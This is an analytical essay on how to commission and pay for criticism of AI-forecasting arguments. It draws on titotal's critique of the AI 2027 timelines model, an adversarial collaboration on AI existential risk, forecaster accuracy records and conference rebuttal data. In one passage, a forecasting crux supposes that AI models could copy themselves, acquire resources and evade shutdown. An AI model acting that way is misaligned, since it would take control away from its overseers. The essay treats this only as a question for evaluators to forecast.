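A panel of six critics might do 18 hours of work in total, or 600. Authors often complain that a reviewer spent an afternoon on something that took them a year. A reviewer can judge in an afternoon whether the steps follow and whether a number looks odd, but will seldom open the code or redo a calculation. Critics can also create work for authors, since an objection like "your model ignores diminishing returns" takes a minute to write and perhaps a week to find out whether it matters. Both complaints are fair, and the dispute over the AI 2027 forecast illustrates both.

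*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. It came with supporting research, including a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) criticises only that model, and is almost as long as the model's own write-up. titotal is a computational physicist with some knowledge of AI who has also written about the motives of AI sceptics. titotal did the work unpaid in spare time.

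It is easy to recruit many reviewers and still get very little reviewing. Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before it came out, but some saw only parts of it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, received the whole website but said he had read "a little piece".

### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler version of the model extends the trend METR measured in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, here 80%. The forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, started from a horizon of 15 minutes and estimated how long it would take to reach that of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put the superhuman coder's horizon at about a month and a half of work, and Lifland put it at ten years.

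They gave a probability of over 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>*n*−1</sup>) = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months

The total stays below 45 months however large *n* gets, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's median date moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

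This follows from the formula. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which on this curve would delay Jurkovic's superhuman coder by only about 15 months, even before counting any help AI gives to research.

The forecasters' organisation, AI Futures Project, gave a reasonable answer to this test in its December 2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. By that logic, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years.

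But this answer doesn't justify the 10% figure, which largely decides the date. The curve would reach infinity after 90 months with 5%, and after 30 months with 15%. titotal objected that the forecasters had chosen 10% without explaining why and had treated it as certain. Lifland later estimated the figure from his own experience of coding projects. He got about 7% comparing tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks, and about 30% comparing weeks with years.

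The forecasters' best argument for a curve of this type is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because the scale is defined by human working time. If such an AI is possible, growth in the horizon must at some point become faster than exponential. This seems right, but it doesn't show when that would happen. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, whereas in the original curve it started at 15 minutes.

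### Running the model backwards

The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. It set the pace of research at 1.1 times normal in 2025 and, in Lifland's median estimate, 8.5 times normal when a superhuman coder arrived. titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that the model implied progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was between 3% and 30%.

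The cause was a bug in how the code moved between the two speeds. It interpolated geometrically, so the halfway speed was the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the gain above normal speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. The geometric mean of those gains is 0.87, which gives a halfway speed of 1.87. When run backwards in time, the faulty version eventually makes research slower than it would have been without AI. Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

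titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months by then. The forecasters agreed with this point so fully that they said it would have suited their own blog.

titotal and Lifland disagreed about what to do when the data don't show which curve is right. titotal thought nobody should base life decisions on such a model, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will transform the job market, and that refusing to state a probability only hides it. One commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested using many different models and giving this one very little weight. That seems sensible, though someone still has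 to choose the weights.

### The check, the bounty and the reply

Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication and agreed to several corrections. One was to drop an argument for the superexponential curve. The forecasters had pointed out that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this makes progress look faster than it is.

The check didn't catch everything. titotal accused the forecasters of leaving a parameter out of their write-up and called this the clearest falsehood in it. The parameter was in a table, and titotal later withdrew the charge. titotal still had a fair complaint. The write-up suggested that the second version of the model used a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the forecasters had entered their own estimates.

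On the day the article appeared, Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They conceded some errors, awarded titotal a $500 bounty and maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They had not had time to look closely at the section on research speed, which contained the evidence of the nine-month bug, and thought the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable.

Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, noticed the gap in the reply and said it was probably the most important thing for Lifland to examine next. A commissioner could likewise ask a third person which objections an author's reply has left unanswered.

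Mowshowitz praised the substance of titotal's criticism and agreed that the forecasters had understated their uncertainty. He also raised a problem that titotal had mentioned only in passing. Lifland and Jurkovic chose final horizons that differed about eightyfold in the simpler version, but gave the same figure for a similar threshold in the other version. However, Mowshowitz thought titotal was judging a forecast of human affairs by the standards of physics. He thought the objections could change the date but did not undermine the basic account of how AI might accelerate.

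He also disliked the tone, starting with the word "bad" in the title. Neel Nanda, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, defended it. Nanda argued that titotal had already discussed the details with the forecasters in private, and wrote the article to tell everyone else that the model did not deserve its prestige. The title had to make that point, in Nanda's view, because many people read only the title. A commissioner can avoid this problem, because a critic who is paid and sure of being read has less need of a harsh title.

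### What changed afterwards

Peter Johnson also received $500 for finding problems in the model. After corrections from both critics and a few from the forecasters themselves, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters consider a change like this normal in a young field. By then, *AI 2027* had already reached most of its audience with a model whose main output was more than two years too early by the forecasters' own later estimate.

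They then rebuilt the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had. Comparing the new model with the old superexponential case, the forecasters traced the difference of about five years to these changes:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
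| New estimates for various inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |

The two-year change includes the bug that titotal's test exposed, but also a problem that titotal had not identified. In the old model, the forecasters had unknowingly assumed that improvements in AI software would not get harder to find. Late in 2025 they also found a coding error in one of their published graphs. titotal had noticed that the doublings on the graph did not shrink at the stated rate, but had not found out why. So even a review of this length left important flaws for others to find.

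Since then the dates have moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, AI Futures Project added two methods that depend less on the disputed curve. One extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extends the trend in AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates similar to those based on time horizons.

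By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that 2027 would bring an AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the world's best human researchers, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If METR's estimates are right, AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later.

So the original date now looks better than the model behind it did. titotal's criticism still stands, since the bugs were real and the forecasters fixed them, but anyone who took it as a reason to dismiss 2027 would have been seriously mistaken. Faults in an argument can lower confidence in its conclusion, but they can't show that the conclusion is false. The commissioner should therefore ask the critic how probable the conclusion is, as well as for a list of faults. titotal didn't give a probability, and Lifland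 complained about this at the time.

### Would a journal have done better?

The economist Tyler Cowen said the episode vindicated his view that arguments about AI doom need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz called this absurd, because titotal's article was itself a review by a peer and had led to corrections. One of his readers replied that journals have good reason to review work before publication, since most people who will ever read *AI 2027* read it before anyone had corrected it. The reader added that journals enforce useful habits, such as declaring conflicts of interest.

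The reader is right about the timing, but a journal might not have found the bug. Referees often spend only a few hours on a paper and may never run its code. titotal spent far longer and ran the model in ways its authors had not tried. A commissioner can get the main benefits of both kinds of review by paying someone to do work like titotal's before publication.

The review also has to come early enough for the authors to act on it. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, someone on the *AI 2027* side explained that the scenario kept its date because, by the time the date needed to change, it was too late to rewrite the whole story to happen a year later.

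### What three hours would have caught

There is a little direct evidence about short reviews. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a quick look at the same code, taken before titotal's article appeared. Its author thought the superexponential curve seemed suspicious and so set its probability to about zero, but didn't discover how strange the curve was and missed several of titotal's other points. The table gives a rough judgement of what a numerate reviewer with three hours and access to the code would have found.

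| Flaw | How to find it | Found in three hours? |
|---|---|---|
| The starting horizon hardly affects the most likely date | Change one number and run the code again | Probably |
| A graph's caption says doublings get 15% easier, but the model uses 10% | Compare the caption with the write-up | Probably |
| The benchmark curve does not feed into the simulation | Search about 300 lines of code | Perhaps |
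| The formula for research speed is wrong | Run the model backwards and compare it with the forecasters' own estimates | Unlikely |
| Software improvements never get harder to find | Work out what the equations assume about research | Unlikely, except for a growth economist |

The flaws near the top are the easiest to explain, but the two at the bottom changed the date more. A three-hour review might therefore have correctly suggested that something was wrong with the model but missed the faults that mattered most. The growth economist is an exception, since an hour from the right specialist can be as useful as a week from someone else.

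### When a narrow check is enough

Critics can find some mistakes just by reading. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks experts for forecasts about AI. Readers reported a flaw in how it had framed one question, and the institute corrected it. To find the flaw, they only had to read the question and think about what an answer would mean. A commissioner who plans to rely on a survey should pay several people to do this before the survey goes out, because respondents who saw only the flawed question can't go back and answer the corrected one.

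Checking a single number can also be enough. Kokotajlo once read a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and disagreed strongly with its conclusion. Looking into the details, he found that Sanders had estimated that running a transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was far too high and said so in a comment. The two then had a productive exchange about that figure rather than arguing about the whole forecast.

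Narrow checks work when the critic can point to a sentence or a number and say what should replace it, but not for a claim such as "90 days is long enough to make the next model safer", which could be false without anything on the page looking wrong.

### Ways to pay

With a fixed fee, the commissioner knows the cost in advance, but the critic has a reason to stop early. That incentive matters little for a first reading but a lot for a search through code. An hourly fee gives the critic a reason to keep going, so it needs a cap and a short progress report partway through.

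A bounty is cheap because it pays only for results, but it favours mistakes that are easy to prove. The *AI 2027* forecasters paid for bugs and other errors they accepted. They rejected titotal's main objection, that they had no good reason to choose their curve. If the author decides what counts as an error, the deepest objections may earn nothing, so an independent editor should decide. Bounties are also small for the work involved. If titotal spent 50 hours on the article, which may well be too low, the bounty came to $10 an hour. titotal wrote it because the forecast kept spreading, and few arguments will spread enough to attract a critic that way.

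Open contests attract many more people. The effective altruism movement's Criticism and Red Teaming Contest in 2022 drew 341 entries and shared $120,000 among 31 of them. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecast AI progress from the amount of computation needed to train a human brain. The prizes averaged about $350 per entry, but nine out of ten entrants received nothing. A judge who spent half an hour on each entry would also need about 170 hours to read them all.

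GiveWell, which recommends charities, ran a narrower competition in the same year, the Change Our Mind Contest, for criticism of its cost-effectiveness analyses. It received around 50 entries and awarded two first prizes of $20,000, one to Noah Haber for criticising how GiveWell handled uncertainty across its analyses, and one to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present for examining its figures for water treatment. GiveWell had already published its calculations, so entrants could show which figure they would change and by how much, which few AI strategy arguments are explicit enough to allow.

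Neither contest can show whether prizes buy better criticism than fees, because nobody paid a comparable group of critics to review the same work. A contest can also produce work other than a list of errors. The *AI 2027* team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and titotal wrote one. A contest is probably a poor choice for a single argument that few people have read. It would be better to pay fixed fees for short readings, capped hourly fees for long ones and small bounties for errors readers find after publication.

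### A budget in stages

The commissioner can combine many short reviews with one long one. The plan below uses 150 hours, and someone with 75 could halve most of the figures. The number of hours for each stage is a matter of judgement.

| Stage | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | Six critics, three hours each | 18 |
| Choosing one or two premises for deep work | Editor | 7 |
| Deep work | Two critics, 40 hours each | 80 |
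| Answers and corrections | Authors | 25 |
| Checking the answers | The same two critics, ten hours each | 20 |

Each critic does the first reading unaided, before any briefing. They list objections, flag any calculation that looks wrong, and say which premise the conclusion seems to depend on most. Fifty critics working three hours each could use up the whole budget, but many would report the same visible flaws, and none would have time to run a model backwards.

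The editor then looks for premises that are both doubtful and important by replacing each doubtful one with a critic's alternative and seeing how much the conclusion changes. For example, when Kokotajlo changed only the superexponential curve in the rebuilt forecasting model to an ordinary exponential one, the predicted date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. A premise with that much influence deserves 40 hours of someone's time. The forecasters' choice of a maximum benchmark score hardly affected the result within the range they tested, so a long argument about it would waste money.

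All critics should review the same fixed version, even if the authors keep improving their work in the meantime. Lifland released an updated model after titotal had written most of the criticism, so titotal had to add a section on the update.

The authors' 25 hours are set aside because good criticism takes time to answer. The editor should rank the objections by how much they could change the conclusion, so that the authors don't spend their time on the easiest ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo's first reply dealt with many points in a day but left out the one that led to a nine-month correction.

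For Amodei's waiting period, the editor would probably choose two premises for a critic to examine in depth. The first is that the wait is long enough to matter. The published estimates rely on a successor to the model titotal criticised, so a critic could spend 40 hours testing that successor in the same way. The second is that developers and evaluators can use the extra time to make models safer. That premise has no code to run, so the critic would have to search past safety evaluations for what people learned in the third month that they had not known in the first.

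If the first readings reveal a mistake that could by itself overturn the conclusion, the editor should send the argument back to the authors before paying for anything else.

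## Running a long exchange between insiders and outsiders

A critic who spends 40 hours on an argument may find its mistakes and still disagree with its author about a premise that no one can show to be mistaken. The two might agree if they had enough time to explain their views. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results, and a version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

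### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were concerned about the risk. They were AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew AI well. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts.

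The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk. Both groups then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for the cruxes of their disagreement. Most of the sceptics also attended three sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exchange and the median concerned participant spent 31.

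Hardly anyone changed their mind. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, which they could have learned from the news. The sceptics' mean estimate fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

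Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two groups still disagreed. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other largely matched what the other had written about itself. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought extinction would take many unlikely steps and that killing everyone is hard. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was a hard technical problem and that competition would make developers careless. Listing the other side's arguments is easier than writing a summary the other side would approve, and some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. But the final medians differed by a factor of more than 160, and misunderstandings that don't show up in the summaries seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

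The result is less surprising given how the institute chose participants. It drew the sceptics from people in an earlier tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, which excluded any superforecaster whom that tournament had persuaded. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved participants for the concerned group and suggested some of the sceptics' reading. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no matching reading list for the concerned group. Open Philanthropy's involvement does not seem to have converted the sceptics, as a funder worried about AI might have hoped it would. However, the study only tested how far committed people move, and undecided people might have moved further.

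### The arithmetic of a crux

Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The group made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For every crux, participants estimated how likely it was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The table shows the forecasts of a typical pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

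| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe risk, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To work out how far apart the two will be in 2030, we need a single probability for the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Blake's 15% is odds of 0.176 (0.15 / 0.85), and Yael's 31.5% is odds of 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, which converts back to a probability of about 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

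0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 percentage points

So learning the answer should narrow the gap by about one point, or between 4% and 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35% because they measure disagreement using KL divergence rather than subtraction.

Resolving the crux is likely to narrow the gap between Blake and Yael, but only because the abilities will probably not appear by 2030, which would reassure Yael a little. If evaluators do find the abilities, the two will disagree more than before, because Yael's estimate will rise and Blake's will barely move.

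The effect is so small because Yael's current 22.9% is already an average of her two conditional estimates, weighted by her own probability for the crux (0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9). Blake's current estimate is the same kind of average. If they thought the crux equally likely, and Yael's estimate stayed above Blake's whether or not the crux occurred, the expected gap would equal the current gap. The one-point improvement comes almost entirely from using 22.2% as the probability of the crux instead of Yael's 31.5%. A good crux is therefore an event to which the two sides assign different probabilities but which they would interpret in the same way.

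Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary example. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. By 2030 they would know whether it had happened, and would then almost agree about the risk.

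The real participants found no crux like this. They disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, the median sceptic gave it 2%, and every sceptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. But they also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

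Each group was most interested in whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Nanda, would halve their risk estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would change their minds.

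Six questions had no value to the median person on either side, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing before companies deploy AI systems. A commissioner could save a good deal of money by identifying such questions early.

These forecasts can't show whether a policy works, though. A law that requires testing might reduce the risk, but Congress might pass it only because AI had proved alarming, which would suggest the risk was higher. Someone whose estimate stays the same after hearing about the law may think these two effects cancel out. For an argument that ends in a recommendation, the commissioner should ask separately what the policy would change if everything else stayed the same.

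### What they still disagreed about

The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88%. The sceptics had more doubts about what would happen afterwards, as did the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report.

Much of this disagreement was about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. The median probability given to at least one of these happening was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. For the period before 2100,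 the medians were 35% and 7.6%.

The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. They expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and delays before businesses adopt new technology. The concerned group started from the history of species. Humans wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived, so this group thought humanity's prospects would be poor once something much more intelligent existed. Both starting points are reasonable, and another month of discussion would not have shown which one fits AI.

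The other big disagreement was over how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Sceptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future without real examples. They also pointed out that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants answered that many things would have to go right for it to survive, which is close to Soares's objection to Carlsmith's six premises.

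The definition of catastrophe may also have made the groups look further apart than they are. In the discussion of the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that focusing on it might be misleading. This is a fair concern, since someone can expect AI to take control without expecting it to kill everyone. But the groups also gave very different median probabilities, 32% and 1%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

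People rarely abandon their theories in other adversarial collaborations either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. Most had found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better. One said that people don't change their minds much: "They just open them a little wider." These findings are probably too positive, because nobody who had started a collaboration and failed to complete it replied. Tetlock, who co-wrote both this survey and the AI study, has also long promoted the method. Still, most of these scholars had an experiment to run at the end, while the participants in the AI study could only wait for 2030.

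### Which group has been right so far

If explanation can't settle the dispute, a commissioner might want to back the group with the better record. The best evidence comes from the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. They include questions on four AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

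| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they were also surprised. These aren't really independent tests, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed them all.

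The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. People who work on a technology may tend to expect too much of it, and AI may have been an exception because it advanced so fast.

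Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing the right group would have.

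Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about existential catastrophe. With 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving trends, a real link could have gone unnoticed. But for now, this record gives no reason to trust one side's estimate for 2100 over the other's.

More recent results also favour the experts on the pace of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who takes part in the LEAP panel, compared various forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The comparison was informal, and Todd had himself predicted fast progress, though he also lists his own misses.

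Experts can also be badly wrong. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

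Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

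Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047, against the experts' 2050. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and strictly they are predictions of when most panellists will agree that it exists. The institute had to correct a similar framing in *Introducing LEAP*.

In the ninth wave, superforecasters also put a higher probability on serious harm than experts did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities of 70% for superforecasters and 62% for experts that an event by 2050 will occur in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Such an event could fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so these forecasts don't show that the gap from 2023 has closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes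 the tenth wave, which covered AI's possible benefits.

The sceptics of 2023 had said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. The changes in LEAP fit that, although its panel consists of different people answering different questions. A commissioner should not assume that superforecasters are better calibrated because they are outside the AI field. The record gives somewhat more reason to listen to insiders on the speed of AI progress, but very little reason to prefer either group on whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

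### When a long exchange is worth the cost

If the median hours are typical, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours on the project, not counting staff time. That is eight times the 150-hour budget for a full review. For most arguments, the money would be better spent on detailed work by two or three critics, who can find errors whether or not anyone changes their mind.

A long exchange makes more sense if the commissioner wants to know why two well-informed groups disagree, and can use the answer even if neither side changes its mind. For example, a foundation that will fund AI safety for ten years could use a list of events to watch for, but a legislator who has to vote next month probably couldn't.

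The dispute should also include a question that people can check before the decision. Suppose two critics are reviewing Amodei's case for a waiting period. One gives a 70% chance that evaluators can make good use of 90 days, and the other gives 20%. They agree to search past safety evaluations for serious problems that came to light only in the third month.

| | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|
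| Chance that the search finds such problems | 80% | 15% |
| Confidence in the premise if it does | 82% | 75% |
| Confidence in the premise if it doesn't | 22% | 10% |

The critics are now 50 points apart. The search will narrow that gap to 7 points if it finds such problems and to 12 if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but real critics could supply their own in an hour, and the search would take weeks.

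A commissioner can test for this cheaply before paying for the full exchange. Thirty-three forecasts at ten minutes each take one critic five and a half hours, so six critics could each complete a similar set in a combined 33 hours. If no question would narrow the gap by more than a few per cent, the exchange is unlikely to produce agreement, and the commissioner can decide whether an explanation of the disagreement is worth paying for.

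AI systems may soon do part of this work. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. He lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge. For now, a commissioner could ask an AI forecaster how likely a crux is to be true, and ask the critics what it would mean if it were.

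If the full exchange goes ahead, someone other than the funder should choose the participants, and each side should assign the other the same amount of reading. The group should include a few people whose estimates of existential risk are in the middle, say between 1% and 10%. They have less of a position to defend, so if they moved towards one side after hearing both, the change would be better evidence about the arguments than anything the 2023 study could produce.

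## What right of reply to give the authors

Most commissioned reviews end with an exchange much shorter than eight weeks, in which the critic writes, the author answers, and the critic may respond once. Before the review starts, the commissioner has to decide what the author may do with the criticism. A right of reply can include five permissions, which the commissioner can grant separately.

| Right | What it can add | What it can hide |
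|---|---|---|
| Correct facts before publication | Fewer misreadings and wrong figures | Sound objections that the author talked the critic out of |
| Answer alongside the criticism | Evidence the critic didn't have | Objections the author chose not to answer |
| Revise the work | A better argument | How weak the first version was |
| Have the last word | An answer to late objections | Faults in that answer |
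| Limit what the critic publishes | Access to confidential evidence | Almost anything |

A right of reply can affect a review before the author uses it. A critic who expects a public answer will probably check their figures more carefully and drop objections that the author could easily refute. Readers lose little by that. But the critic may also drop a doubt they can't yet prove, like the superforecasters' general sense that Carlsmith's estimate was too high, because the author could make it look foolish in one sentence. To keep such doubts in the review, the commissioner can let each critic add a page of them that the author may read but not answer.

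An author who sees the whole draft of a review to correct its facts can also argue with its verdict, so it is safer for the editor to send only the passages that report a fact or describe the argument. If the author may also revise the work before the review is published, the critic can end up helping to edit it, suggesting how to fix a premise without asking whether the conclusion should be kept.

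Giving either side the last word creates a problem. A critic who knows the author will reply last has to guess the reply and answer it in advance, which makes the review long and guarded. A critic who replies last can save the best objection until the author can no longer respond. If the author can block publication, the critic may leave out whatever they expect the author to cut, and the finished review would then omit something important without showing any redactions.

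### What reviewers do after a rebuttal

The closest evidence on replies comes from machine-learning conferences, where authors answer their reviewers in a written rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and each may then change their rating.

People disagree sharply about whether a right of reply is worthwhile. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* quotes an organiser of a 2013 conference who called the rebuttal phase "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors". It also cites a 2015 survey in which 96% of authors wanted the chance to write a rebuttal. Early data mostly supported the organiser. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 4,000 reviews from a 2018 conference on language technology and found that replies had only a marginal effect, mainly on borderline papers. A reviewer's final score depended mostly on their first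 score and on how far it was from the other reviewers' scores.

Ratings change more often at ICLR. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, followed papers from their first ratings to the final decision. In 2025, about 30% of ratings rose after rebuttal and discussion, and 1.5% fell. Reviewers who had started well below their colleagues were the most likely to change their ratings. About three in ten papers had a lone low rating, at least two points below each of the others. That rating rose in half of these cases. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers whose lone low rating rose and 19% of those whose lone low rating stayed the same.

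The records can't show whether the higher rating led to the acceptance or the reviewer gave in once the decision looked settled. A rebuttal contains only arguments for the paper, so a reviewer who honestly changes their mind after reading one will usually raise the rating. The upward drift therefore doesn't prove that reviewers were merely giving in.

### Agreement without new information

Reviewers of the same paper agreed much more after the process than before it. In 2025 the correlation between their ratings rose from 0.15 to 0.33. This doesn't necessarily mean that discussion brought them closer to the truth, though an organiser could easily read it that way.

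Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much agreement could arise if nobody learned anything. They fitted a model to the first ratings and used it to simulate papers of known quality. They then changed each simulated rating by as much as a real reviewer had changed theirs, choosing from reviewers whose first rating was the same and was about as far from the other reviewers' ratings. Nothing about the paper itself affected the change.

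| Replay of ICLR 2025 | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviewers of a paper | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Selected papers that belonged in the top 32% by quality | 61.3% | 57.7% |

The replay produced about three-fifths of the real increase in agreement and selected worse papers. About a third of the papers that rose onto the list belonged there, compared with half of those they pushed off. The selection was presumably worse because low ratings contain some information about a paper, and part of it is lost when some reviewers raise low ratings and hardly anyone lowers a high one.

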